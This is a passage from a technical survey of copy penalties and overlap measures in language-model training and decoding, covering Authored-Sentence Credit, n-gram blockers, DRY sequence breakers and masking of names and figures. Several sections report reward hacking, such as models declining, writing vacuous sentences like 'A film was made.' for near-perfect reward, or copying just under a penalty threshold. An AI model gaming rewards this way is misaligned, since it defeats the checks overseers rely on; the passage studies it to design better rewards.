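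There is no sign that the penalty made false statements more common in the trained Llama models. Gemma-4-31B judged 12.2% of the sentences that the penalised Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself to be unsupported, compared with 12.5% for its control and 17.9% before training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figure was 16.7% both with and without the penalty, down from 24.9% before training. These averages cover all kinds of error, so they could mask a small rise in false names, but they fit the prediction that omission earns more reward than falsehood.

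The penalised models' answers also covered less of what readers needed. On the three collections with reference answers, they conveyed 31.4% of the key points, as scored by Gemma-4-31B, compared with 42.0% for the controls and 45.0% for the untrained models. This test compares meaning instead of exact strings, so rewording alone wouldn't lower the score.

### Credit for each sentence

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). Instead of deducting points for copying across a whole answer, it gives every sentence its own credit:

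$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big)$$

Here $y_s$ is the sentence, $q$ is now the question, $P$ is the set of passages, and $g$ is the checker's estimated probability of support. The first factor is zero if at least half of the sentence's words lie inside five-word matches. The second is zero if the sentence is vacuous. The third depends on how confident the checker is that the passages support the sentence:

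$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

A probability of 0.5 or less earns nothing, 0.6 earns 0.26, 0.9 earns 0.85 and certainty earns 1.

ASC then standardises these credits over all the sentences in the eight answers and gives each token the advantage of its sentence. In one of the paper's examples, an answer contains a copied sentence, a vacuous sentence and a supported sentence that the model wrote itself. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5 because the checker accepted every sentence. ASC gave the third sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

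This removes the benefit of declining, since a refusal that the checker accepts from the question alone is vacuous and earns nothing. Qwen3.5-9B's refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2% across the five collections, and its answers grew from 97 words to 109. Over all 20 combinations of model and collection, the rate of unsupported self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Every model's exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its untrained score, so copying less doesn't necessarily mean losing names and figures.

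Human annotators confirmed the main improvement on a smaller sample. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one self-written sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 24.8% of the ASC sentences were unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

ASC models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had correctly declined. On 181 such questions, the judge preferred the untrained models' refusals, and ASC's win rate was 32.3%.

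### Copying just below the threshold

A rule with a cut-off at 50% could teach a model to copy 49% of each sentence. To test for this, the researchers counted the self-written sentences with a copy share between 40% and 50%. These sentences made up 9.2% of the total after ASC training, down from 11.3% before. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 40%, the trained models still produced fewer copied sentences than the untrained ones in every combination of model and collection.

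They also looked for sentences that follow a passage closely but change enough words to break up the five-word matches. Near-copies with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.8 became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. This is good evidence against widespread near-copying, though neither test shows whether a changed word was part of a name.

Under the cut-off, a sentence can copy names and still earn credit if it has enough other words. One ClapNQ question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. Both the control and the penalised version of Qwen3.5-4B declined to answer, although the passage covered the subject. The ASC version listed seven lottery games, from Fantasy 5 to Powerball, in a run of 16 words that matches the passage exactly. The run made up about a third of its sentence, so the sentence could still earn credit. A penalty on the answer's copy share would have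 counted all 16 words.

Quotations do worse because they tend to make up more of the sentence. A sentence that quotes Strathern's 13 words earns nothing unless it contains at least 14 other words. "Strathern wrote" followed by the quotation therefore earns no credit, the same as an invented statement. Under $R - \lambda c(y)$, it would have lost at most 0.123. ASC could even favour an inaccurate quotation. The earlier misquotation, with "the target" and "to make", contains no five-word match, so it earns credit whenever the checker accepts it.

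Pham and colleagues leave verbatim quotation to ordinary faithfulness rewards, but their results only partly support this. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the plain reward without a KL penalty, its copy share on ASQA fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned an average reward of 0.998 with an exact match of 0.5 out of 100. The KL penalty prevented this, and the Llama control kept copying about half of its words, but the plain reward does not favour an exact quotation over a supported paraphrase.

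For an application that needs quotations, ASC without its copying test may be a better starting point. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B this way to see what the test contributed. Across the five collections, the copy share rose from 28.1% to 33.3%, and vacuous sentences fell from 27.9% to 11.2%. This version would still need a separate check that each quotation is exact.

### A penalty on words the task requires

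The penalty conflicts with the task most clearly when the prompt lists words that the output must contain. Ramamurthy and colleagues met this problem with CommonGen, a task in which a model receives a few concepts and must write a sensible sentence that uses all of them. Given "man", "throw" and "frisbee", the model might write "a man is throwing a frisbee".

When researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, it learned to repeat the listed concepts to raise its reward. They therefore subtracted 1 from the reward if n-grams from the prompt overlapped with the output. That is a severe deduction for rewards such as ROUGE, whose maximum is 1. If the rule counted single words, even an ideal sentence that used the concepts in their listed form would trigger it. With longer n-grams, the model could use all the concepts and avoid the penalty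 by putting other words between them.

The researchers tried each of six task rewards with both PPO and NLPO, their variant of PPO that blocks unlikely tokens. In these 12 penalised set-ups, the outputs contained between 49% and 89% of the required concepts, compared with 91% for the untrained model. According to the paper, the penalty didn't stop the reward hacking either.

There are no matching results without the penalty, so the results don't show whether it caused the lower coverage. The choice of task reward made a large difference. With NLPO, coverage was 82% when the reward was METEOR, a measure of agreement with human-written sentences, and 57% when it was SPICE, which compares the meaning of the two texts. The untrained model's 91% coverage did not indicate good writing, since its BLEU score, the measure of agreement used earlier for translations, was 0.006 out of 1.

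A better starting model solved the problem without a penalty. After supervised training on human-written sentences, T5-base covered 94% of the concepts. Reinforcement learning then raised coverage to 96–98%. The paper reports that the repetition did not occur in these runs, so the researchers left the penalty out. For a task that requires the prompt's words, training the model on good sentences seems much safer than penalising it for using them.

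### Training a model to copy more

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* and train models to reuse more of the source. They first compared six models' answers to 839 RAGTruth questions and found that models with higher coverage and density tended to make fewer unsupported statements.

Their method first uses three kinds of prompt to produce answers with a lot of copied text. In the first, a model selects and orders sentences from the source, and in the second, it adds short links between copied passages. In the third, one model writes an answer and another reviews it, and they repeat this until the answer copies enough. The researchers then filter and rank the answers and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to train a model to prefer the best high-copying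 ones. They needed only 365 questions with their source passages.

FaithEval uses passages that contradict what a model learned in training, and the correct response is to follow the passage. The trained Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the strongest rival method, which used 18,000 training examples. On ordinary passages, average accuracy across three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

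ConFiQA, another test with altered passages, also provides some evidence about exact strings, because it records how often an answer exactly matches the reference. On its hardest set, Llama-3-8B scored 75.9% after the training, while a method that used only prompting scored 53.6%. But the rival trained on 18,000 examples, which included data from ConFiQA, scored 80.9%, so more copying is not the only way to preserve the required words. The gains from the training may also not come from copying alone, because the preferred answers in the DPO pairs ended with the correct conclusion, while some of the rejected ones ended with a wrong one.

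Strict copying made the text less fluent. With Mistral-7B, answers made only from reordered source sentences had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of 47.3, compared with 21.0 for the reviewed answers. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to rely on its source may reproduce the source's errors word for word. Their success on FaithEval, where the passages are wrong by design, shows how strong that tendency can be. Must-copy spans have the same limitation, since an exact copy of a wrong dose could harm a patient.

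### Abstractiveness and factuality

Summarisation researchers had already studied this conflict as a trade-off between factuality and abstractiveness, which is how far a summary uses its own wording. Pham and colleagues cite Ladhak and colleagues' *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022) and a 2023 study by Dreyer and colleagues for the finding that faithfulness scores favour copied text, so an apparent gain in faithfulness often comes from more copying. They also cite Roit and colleagues (2023), who found that rewarding a model for summaries that follow logically from their source can make its summaries more consistent but less informative.

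Pham and colleagues sorted 131,087 RAGTruth sentences by copy share. Human annotators had found errors in 13.7% of the sentences in the lowest tenth and 0.6% of those in the highest. A copy penalty pushes a model towards writing sentences with a low copy share. Rewording may not cause all the additional errors, though, because models may copy when a passage answers the question directly and write their own sentences when the question is harder.

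Long and colleagues treat this pattern as a reason to copy more, because accurate copied sentences help readers who want a reliable answer. Pham and colleagues regard the gain as reward hacking and add that readers may not want pasted text. They cite a 2023 study of generative search engines by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which answers with more precise citations contained more text copied from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

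The ASC results suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. A checker not used in training assessed every answer sentence, including the copied ones. The unsupported share fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, even though the models copied less. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the unsupported share fell from 13.4% to 10.5% and the copy share from 38.9% to 28.6%. Copying fell much less than under the copy penalty, which reduced the copy share to 11.8%, and the model kept nearly all of its exact-match score.

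## Exemption lists and minimum match lengths

The two simplest fixes keep the overlap measure and change what it ignores. An exemption list names tokens, strings or patterns that the penalty skips. A minimum match length makes the penalty skip every copied run shorter than a set number of words. A developer sets both in advance, so neither needs software that finds the names and quotations in each document.

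### The blocker for DeepSeek-OCR

DeepSeek-OCR turns images of documents into text. vLLM's guide to running the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-OCR*, recommends an n-gram blocker, which bans repeated token sequences. The n-gram size is 30, so the blocker bans a token only when it would complete a repeated sequence of 30 tokens. The window is 90, which limits the search for repeats to roughly the last 90 tokens. The whitelist exempts two tokens from the ban, the HTML tags that open and close a table cell. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-OCR-2* gives the same settings for the model's successor.

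Empty cells show why a table needs the exemption. In a row of 16 empty cells, the opening and closing tags alternate, so tokens 3 to 32 repeat tokens 1 to 30. Token 32 is the tag that closes the sixteenth cell. Without the whitelist, the blocker would forbid that tag, and the model would have to write something in a cell that is blank on the page.

vLLM's published settings code leaves the blocker off unless the user gives an n-gram size. The window defaults to 100, and the whitelist is empty by default. The code passes the whitelist as a set of token IDs to a separate class that does the blocking, and that class probably never forbids a token in the set. If so, whitelisting protects a token only when it comes last in a repeated sequence, and doesn't exempt the rest of the sequence. If a table row had twelve cells, one per month, each containing a single-token zero, all the whitelisted tags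 would get through, but the blocker would forbid the twelfth zero.

The search window also exempts text whose earlier copy lies outside it, such as a 40-token legal notice that recurs two pages later. A window long enough to reach the earlier copy removes this protection. vLLM's *Unlimited OCR*, a guide to a similar model from Baidu, requires a blocker with a size of 35 and a window of 128, or 1,024 for documents of several pages, and lists no whitelist. If short pages all end with the same confidentiality notice of 35 tokens or more, the blocker could break the notice on the second page.

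These blockers were designed to stop loops, not to stop a model from copying a source text. The source is an image, and the prompt is a short instruction such as "Free OCR". A loop can run for hundreds of tokens, so a limit of 30 still catches it, but pasted sentences are often shorter than 30 tokens and would be missed.

### Exempting the prompt

Some software can exempt the whole source document. In the Transformers library, the repetition penalty's `prompt_ignore_length` setting specifies how many tokens to skip at the start of the text. A Chinese-language blog post, *repetition_penality的作用与实现* (2025), reproduces the code. If the setting equals the length of the prompt, the penalty ignores the source and applies only to tokens the model has already generated.

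In the running example, "Board" then keeps its 92% probability when the model first writes "the European Data Protection Board". After that, the name is in the output, so the penalty applies at the next mention, and "Board" falls to 38% if the scores are the same as before. The setting protects only the first mention of each name. It also means the penalty no longer discourages copying, which suits a user who only wanted to prevent loops.

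Hugging Face's tool for banning phrases from the prompt takes a sequence length and the prompt's tokens, and has no documented setting for exempting particular words. OpenNMT, a translation toolkit, lets users list strings to exempt from its own blocker with the `ignore_when_blocking` option.

### Sequence breakers

DRY, a penalty available in llama.cpp and other programs for running models locally, combines an exemption list with a minimum length. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the definition. For each candidate token, the software looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs earlier and was followed there by the candidate. If the run has $n$ tokens and $n$ is at least the allowed length $L$, the candidate's score becomes

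$$z' = z - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

The paper's main tests use $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$, although its informal description starts the penalty one token later. "the European Data Protection" is a four-token match, so the penalty lowers the logit of "Board" by $0.8 \times 1.75^2 = 2.45$. The probability of "Board" drops from 92% to 51%, about level with "Supervisor". If the word before "the" also matches the source, the probability of "Board" drops to 14%.

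DRY's exemption list consists of sequence breakers, which by default are the newline, the colon, the double quotation mark and the asterisk. DRY never penalises a breaker, and a match can't extend across one, so the match count starts again after it. To test the breakers' effect, Weidmann and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write tables and dialogues, which constantly reuse the same punctuation. DRY penalised a format-required token at 1.2% of steps with the breakers and 28.4% without them.

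SillyTavern's *Common Settings*, the documentation for a chat interface, tells users to add names to the breaker list if they want the model to repeat them exactly. This works, but it also exempts the words just after each name. If "Board" is a breaker, the next two words carry no penalty because the count resets to zero. In a news story with a name in every sentence, the names would keep resetting the count, so a pasted passage would be penalized much less than without the list.

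The advice can also backfire in llama.cpp. According to Debian's manual page, adding a breaker on the command line clears the four defaults, so a user who adds one name without retyping the defaults removes the protection for newlines and quotation marks.

Quotation marks don't exempt the words between them from the penalty. If a model quotes Strathern's sentence from its prompt, the opening mark resets the match length, and DRY doesn't penalise the first two words. The deduction then grows with every word. If each word is one token and the comma is ignored, it reaches 13 points at "ceases", the eighth word, and 215 at the last. A 13-point deduction makes a word about 500,000 times less likely relative to one that DRY doesn't penalise.

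The paper's results provide little evidence about whether DRY damages exact copies. The tests included prompts that ask for verbatim copying and others that need repeated names, labels or refrains. On both kinds, DRY reduced how often the output continued a sequence from earlier in the text, by about half for the repeated names and labels. A correct copy of the prompt continues an earlier sequence at nearly every step, so this reduction, which Weidmann and colleagues treat as an improvement, could mean that the copies got worse. The paper does not report how many copies were accurate.

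Its human evaluation is more informative about names. Raters preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and that of an ordinary repetition penalty of 1.15 in 8%. In their comments, they often complained that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists or produced the wrong speaker names.

### Where lists fail

A whitelist works for table tags because there are only two and they are known in advance. It can't cover every name and figure a news summariser must reproduce, because the news will mention people and companies that were unknown when the developer wrote the list, and the number of possible figures is unlimited.

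An exemption list can help when someone writes it for a particular document. For the data-protection source, exempting the date, the Board's name and the figure lowers the faithful rewrite's single-word overlap from 75% to 60%, while a pasted copy stays at 100%. But someone has to read each source to write its list, which is impractical for thousands of training documents. Masking is based on the idea that software could do that reading.

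Patterns cover some of the open-ended cases. A rule that skips any word containing a digit handles 1,482 and the part number MAX934 without listing either. It misses quantities written in words, such as the "few hundred kilohms" that a paraphrasing tool garbled in the nursing paper. Capital letters are a worse guide to names, because they also mark the first word of every sentence and, in German, every noun. A rule based on capitals would also miss defined legal terms such as "controller", which are often written without one. The software has to apply such a rule before it converts the text to lower case.

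The same string can be a required name in one place and optional wording in another. The list for the data-protection source includes "May", for the date. After the software lowercases the text, that entry also exempts the verb "may". If the same list were used for a lease, a single-word penalty would ignore every copied "may" but still count every copied "shall". Similarly, exempting "Data" for the Board's name also exempts it in "personal data". A longer entry, such as the Board's full name, avoids most of these unintended exemptions, but it doesn't exempt the short form "the Board" when a summary uses it.

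Exempting a name is harder in software that works on tokens, because the name may not have tokens of its own. If the vocabulary splits "Piccard" into "Picc" and "ard", the list has to exempt both tokens, and "ard" is then exempt in any other word that contains that token. Many vocabularies also have different tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, so the list needs both versions.

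Code has enough fixed vocabulary to make an exemption list worthwhile. In its *DrySequenceBreakers* documentation, the software vendor Aspose suggests adding braces, brackets and semicolons to DRY's list. A developer could also add a programming language's keywords. But the names of a user's own files and database columns are as open-ended as the names in a news story.

### What a minimum length protects

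A minimum match length needs no exemption list, but it protects a short span only if the words around it don't also match the source. The table shows how many adjoining words a model can copy along with each span before the penalty applies. "Penalised" means the span alone is long enough to trigger the penalty.

| Span | Words | Minimum 3 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 10 | Minimum 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
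| 1,482 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| Bertrand Piccard | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| 12 May 2025 | 3 | Penalised | 1 | 6 | 26 |
| European Data Protection Board | 4 | Penalised | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| the tenant shall give written notice | 6 | Penalised | Penalised | 3 | 23 |
| The line of code that checks a balance | 7 | Penalised | Penalised | 2 | 22 |
| Strathern's sentence about measures | 13 | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | 16 |
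| A fifty-word contract clause | 50 | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |

A minimum match length of three words protects little beyond isolated figures and two-word names. A minimum of five protects most names if the model rewords the text next to them. Ten looks reasonable for news summaries because it leaves room for a long name and a few words around it. A minimum of ten still penalises most full-sentence quotations, and it also penalises lists of required names. The seven lottery games in the ClapNQ answer, for example, make a run of 16 words.

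With a minimum match length of 30 words, the penalty hardly applies to summaries. A typical *Newsroom* summary is shorter than that, so a model could copy all of it from the article without penalty. The penalty still applies to 50-word clauses, long quotations and complete programs that must be reproduced exactly. Any minimum high enough to exempt them would also exempt a pasted paragraph of the same length.

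A minimum match length of a given number of tokens covers less text than one of the same number of words, since many words have more than one token. In *Word repetition with Transformers*, a discussion on the OpenNMT forum, a user asks what length to choose for a model that splits words into pieces. In the example, the model translates "Hello" as "Bonjour bonjour", in the pieces "Bon", "jour", "bon", "jour". A ban on repeated pairs would miss this repetition because "Bon" and "bon" are different pieces. A ban on repeated single pieces would catch it but also prevent any word from occurring twice. The reply was that the user would have to experiment.

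The right minimum also depends on the kind of text. Aspose's *DryAllowedLength* suggests raising DRY's allowed length from 2 to between 4 and 6 for code and formatted output. At 6, DRY doesn't penalize the Board's name, or an opening such as `for i in range(` if each word and symbol is one token. The last word of Strathern's sentence still loses 23 points, which effectively bans it.

Some evidence suggests that the harm from a short minimum match length is not limited to names. Weidmann and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

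| Setting | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated four-token sequences | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY, allowed length 2 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

Solving a problem often means restating its quantities, so a drop under the four-token ban is plausible. The DRY row suggests that a short minimum does much less damage when the penalty starts gently and has breakers. These results need some caution because Weidmann invented DRY and the ban may have been longer than the paper states. In the main experiment, 4.3% of tokens under the ban extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens, which a four-token ban should make impossible.

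### Copying in pieces

The cost of a minimum length is that a model can copy nearly everything by changing a word just before each run reaches the limit. With a minimum of $n$ words, it can copy $n-1$, change one and continue, so the largest share it can copy without a deduction is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

By changing one word in every stretch as long as the minimum match, a model could copy 67% of a text without penalty when the minimum is three words, 80% when it is five, 90% when it is ten and 97% when it is thirty. In a 300-word article, it would have to change 100, 60, 30 or 10 words respectively. Raising the minimum to protect longer quotations therefore makes the penalty easier to evade, and a reader would hardly notice ten changed words in an article.

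The model can also change the wrong words. A careful writer would change ordinary wording and leave the names and figures alone. A test for five-word matches gives the same credit for changing "a" to "the" as for changing "shall" to "may", so only the rest of the reward can steer the model towards the harmless change.

A blocker that also counts sequences in the prompt produces this pattern without any training. If it bans repeated four-token sequences, a model that would otherwise keep copying can write three tokens from the source but not the fourth. After writing something else, it can copy another three. The token count determines where each change occurs, so a change can easily fall in the middle of a name.

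A model may not learn to do this from a reward. Pham and colleagues tested for copying just below their cut-off, as described in the previous section, and found no sign of it. Those tests used five-word matches and a reward that withheld credit sentence by sentence, so they are weaker evidence about a minimum of ten or thirty words, where a model needs far fewer changes to avoid a match. A model also has an incentive to stay close to a passage, because the checker accepted sentences the model wrote itself more often the closer they were to one.

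People sometimes change words to escape a matching test, as the tortured phrases show, but they also copy in pieces for other reasons. The people who wrote the ClapNQ answers faced no copy penalty, yet most of their answers join wording from separate sentences of the passage. A run of four copied words followed by a new one looks the same whether the writer was combining facts or avoiding a limit.

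A developer can watch for the pattern without penalising it. In the 300-word example with a five-word minimum, the copy share is zero, but coverage, which has no minimum length, is still 80%. If coverage stays high during training while the copy share falls towards zero, the model is probably breaking up its copied text instead of writing its own. Adding coverage to the penalty would discourage this, but it would also penalise every copied name and figure again.

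## Masking protected spans before measuring overlap

Masking replaces the exemption list with software that reads each source, marks the text that has to stay exact and leaves it out of the overlap calculation. The penalty then applies only to wording that the model could have changed.

### Building the mask

The software first searches the source for protected spans. A named entity recogniser, a program that labels people, organisations, places and similar items, finds most of the names. Pattern matching finds figures, dates and citations such as "Article" followed by a number. The software finds quotations by their quotation marks and code by its code fences (the rows of backticks around code in a chat answer). This search must run before the software strips out punctuation.

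Next, the software looks for the same spans in the output, and it should allow for harmless differences. Metales and colleagues lowercase each entity and drop a leading "the". *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which checked 91,953 rewritten abstracts for lost content, deletes the commas that group digits, so 1,482 matches 1482. The search should also match whole spans rather than the single words in them.

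Recognisers are inconsistent, so comparing their results on the source and the output is unreliable. In an example from *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (2019), the recogniser labelled "Airbus A380" as an entity in a claim but missed "A380" in the evidence for it. Searching the output for spans already found in the source avoids this inconsistency, though a search for "Airbus A380" won't find "A380" on its own either.

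### Where placeholders come from

Translation researchers replaced protected text with placeholders years before anyone trained chat models. According to *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021), work from 2015 and 2016 used them for rare words and technical terms. Using a single placeholder for everything lost too much information, so later systems used a different one for each type of entity. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes one that replaced names and numbers before translation and put back the original string or its translation afterwards. In the training data, the system accepted an entity only if the other language had an entity of the same type in the corresponding place.

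*Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (2017) describes how Booking.com used regular expressions to find the distances, times and property names in its travel listings. The company's engineers also collected the sentences in which the patterns found different numbers of entities in the two languages. A developer could check a mask the same way, since a mismatch often means that a pattern has missed something.

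Systems that write text from tables of facts use the same technique, called delexicalisation. In a competition to generate restaurant descriptions, template-based entries replaced nearly every value with placeholders, according to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). Most of the learned systems that used placeholders replaced only the restaurant's name and the nearby landmark, which usually appear verbatim, and let the model word the rest. *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) warns that incorrect or incomplete replacement makes the input inconsistent and the output worse.

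Masking a name in a copy penalty removes a reason for the model to change it, but doesn't guarantee that the model will get it right. The mask exists only in the scoring code, so the model still has to write every letter. In contrast, a translator using placeholders never has to spell the name, because software inserts it.

### Three masks on the same sentence

Suppose the mask for the data-protection source protects "Article 17", "12 May 2025", "European Data Protection Board", "1,482", "personal data" and "without undue delay". These spans make up 15 of the source's 25 words. The faithful rewrite contains all of them except "Article 17", so 13 of its 24 words are protected.

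One method replaces each span with a numbered placeholder and then counts n-grams as usual. Another keeps the words but drops every n-gram that touches a protected one. The last method finds matches in the complete text, marks the words inside them, and sets the penalty to zero on the protected words:

$$c_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{\sum_j (1-m_j)\,k_j}{\sum_j (1-m_j)}$$

Here $k_j$ is 1 if word $j$ lies inside a match, and $m_j$ is 1 if the word is protected. The table compares the rewrite with a verbatim copy of the source.

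| Method | Rewrite, 3-word windows | Copy, 3-word windows | Rewrite, 5-word windows | Copy, 5-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 8 of 22 | 23 of 23 | 2 of 20 | 21 of 21 |
| Placeholders | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Touched windows dropped | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 0 |
| Zero on protected words | 2 of 11 words | 10 of 10 words | 1 of 11 words | 10 of 10 words |

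With trigrams, all three masks separate the rewrite from the copy. Dropping windows gives the cleanest result for the rewrite, but the copy's score then depends on just two trigrams, "the controller shall" and "controller shall erase". With five-word windows, the copy has none left to count.

Masking can also reverse the incentive to get a name wrong. The earlier short summary read "The European Data Protection Board cited 1,482 complaints on 12 May 2025", and the false version changed "Board" to "Supervisor" and "1,482" to "1,428". Without a mask, the accurate sentence shares 5 of its 10 trigrams with the source and the false one shares 4, so the errors reduce the penalty. When the software drops every trigram that touches a protected span, the accurate sentence has nothing left to penalise. The mask doesn't cover the wrong name because it doesn't match the protected one, so the false sentence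 keeps 7 trigrams, 2 of which match the source.

That result depends on matching the output against the source's own spans. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) instead ran a recogniser on both texts and replaced every entity with "NAME" so that names would not affect a classifier. In a copy penalty, this masking would make the Board and the Supervisor identical.

Numbered placeholders avoid that problem but still match one another. The seven lottery games in the ClapNQ answer would become seven placeholders in the same order as in the source, enough to fill a five-token window. The scoring code therefore has to ignore windows made up mostly of placeholders. Deleting the spans is no better, because it joins words that were not next to each other, creating phrases such as "erase said the" in the source.

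Setting the penalty to zero on protected words resembles a published method for style transfer, where a model rewrites a negative review as a positive one. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, reward each token for sharing n-grams with the input and multiply that reward by $(1 - \text{mask})$. The mask covers words that carry the style, so the model loses no reward for changing "bland" to "delicious". A copy penalty would use the same multiplication to protect words that must stay.

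Upadhyay and colleagues also give each token only its own reward. Under basic GRPO, a name that is not penalized would still receive the same advantage as the copied prose around it.

### Minimum counts and denominators

Two trigrams are a poor basis for a reward. If the copy only changes "shall" to "must", both trigrams stop matching and its score falls from 100% to zero, although 24 of its 25 words are still copied. Setting the penalty to zero on protected words gives a much steadier score. After the same change, nine of the ten unprotected words still lie inside matches, so the score falls only to 90%.

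A developer could refuse to score an answer with too few countable windows, for example fewer than 20. Plagiarism researchers use similar minimums. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared the seven-word sequences in about 757,000 physics, mathematics and computer science papers. They removed reference lists, quotations where they could find them, and sequences common to many papers. When looking for habitual copiers, they counted an overlap with somebody else's paper only if it had at least 20 of the remaining sequences, roughly seven sentences. They set this threshold partly to exclude matches that the clean-up had missed, such as a restated theorem or an occasional block quotation.

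A three-sentence answer would never reach that number. A high minimum exempts short answers altogether, and the models in the copy-penalty experiments already tended to write less.

The score depends on the denominator as well as the number of matches. Dividing the copy's two matches by its two countable trigrams gives 100%, while dividing by all 23 gives 9%, a quarter of what the faithful rewrite scored without a mask. Dividing by all trigrams also lets a model lower the score of copied prose by adding protected names and quotations, but dividing by only the countable ones can exaggerate a single match. For example, the accurate short summary has only four unprotected words. Under the zero method with trigrams, two of them, "the" and "on", lie inside matches, so the summary scores 50%.

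Citron and Ginsparg left out common sequences when detecting copying. They counted those sequences when estimating what fraction of a paper was reused, because they thought the full count better reflected how much an author relied on earlier text.

A possible compromise for a copy penalty is to use the zero method but ignore any five-word match that contains fewer than two unprotected words. The rewrite then scores 0 of 11, the accurate short summary scores 0 of 4, and the verbatim copy still scores 10 of 10. These scores come from one invented sentence, and a real test could easily expose problems with the compromise. But it keeps the score from depending on the few windows that fall between protected spans.

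The measure also needs a rule for answers with no text left to count after masking. The role-playing penalty assigns the maximum deduction when there is no usable sentence, and Metales and colleagues flag a report as a copy if it contains no names, numbers or quotations. With masking, either convention would penalize an answer for consisting entirely of required text. Scoring such answers as zero would exempt a pasted paragraph dense with names. It seems better to leave them out of the copy penalty and record how often they occur.

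### Missed spans and wrong boundaries

If the recogniser misses the Board's name, dropping trigrams that touch a protected span does little to help the rewrite. Three trigrams from the name are counted again, and the score is 3 of 10, or 30%, close to the 36% without any mask. The recogniser is more likely to miss at least one span in a long document. If it finds each span with 95% probability, independently of the others, it finds all the spans in a document with 20 of them only 36% of the time.

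In their study of rewritten news, Metales and colleagues replaced the recogniser in their copy test with rules for capitalised names, numbers and quotations. The share of phi4's rewrites that the test caught fell from 91% to 82%. For rewrites with invented details, it fell from 74% to 57%. The recogniser was clearly better, but the comparison is rough because these figures measure how well the whole test worked, not how many names each method found.

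News is also an easier case than law or medicine. None of the 16 entity types in that study covers drugs, diseases such as "congenital muscular dystrophy", or defined legal terms such as "personal data". A specialised recogniser can add types, but its accuracy score measures how often it finds what its annotators chose to label. Annotators of medical records may label every drug but leave out the word "not", which a faithful summary needs just as much. A developer working in law or medicine therefore has to mark the must-copy spans in some of their own documents by hand and count how many the software finds.

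A recogniser can find the right item but get its boundaries wrong. *Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) replaces numbers with symbols and splits "137Kg" so that only the digits are replaced. This suits translation, but a mask that covered only the digits would leave the unit unprotected, and a model could avoid a match by changing "2.5 mg" to "2.5 g", a dose a thousand times larger.

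Masked spans that are too wide can hide copying. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use, lets instructors exclude reference lists. If its usual detection algorithm is unavailable, the software searches for an opening word such as "literature" or "resources" and excludes the text that follows until it reaches a closing word such as "appendix" or "table", according to Turnitin's guide *How exclusion filters refine the Similarity Report*. A student whose essay has a section called "Resources" halfway through could have the rest of the essay excluded.

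Protecting more spans can let copying go unpenalised, even when each span should be protected. The mask in the worked example leaves out the legal term "controller". Adding it removes the copy's last two trigrams under the dropping method, so the pasted source is not penalised at all. The zero method still penalises all nine of the copy's remaining words.

Two plagiarism detectors provide evidence from real documents. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues searched an earlier version of the same scientific archive and excluded seven-word sequences shared by papers from at least four different authors. The most frequent of these 429,258 sequences was "this work was supported in part by". Of the first 20 suspicious pairs checked by hand, 16 were clear plagiarism. Two of the four false alarms came from text that a better mask would have removed: a passage by Einstein that both papers quoted, and reference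 lists that the software had failed to separate from the articles.

Metales and colleagues tested a copy detector before and after masking. Of 150 pairs of news articles the detector had linked as copies, 27 were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing every line that occurred in at least 20 articles eliminated 24 of the 27 false matches but also lost 7 of the 123 real ones. An AI assistant had drafted the labels, though two of the researchers checked a subset without seeing the assistant's labels. The researchers chose what to mask by frequency instead of by type, which works for boilerplate but would miss a name that appears in a single article.

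### Contracts and code

Masking relies on protected text being a small part of the document. In a lease, the names and dates are easy to mark, but words like "shall" and "written" also have to stay. If the mask covers only the names and dates, the penalty still pushes the model to change the words that define the duty. If it covers every clause, almost the whole lease is exempt from the penalty. No recogniser can find a sensible boundary between these extremes, because how much each word matters depends on how the reader wants to use the summary.

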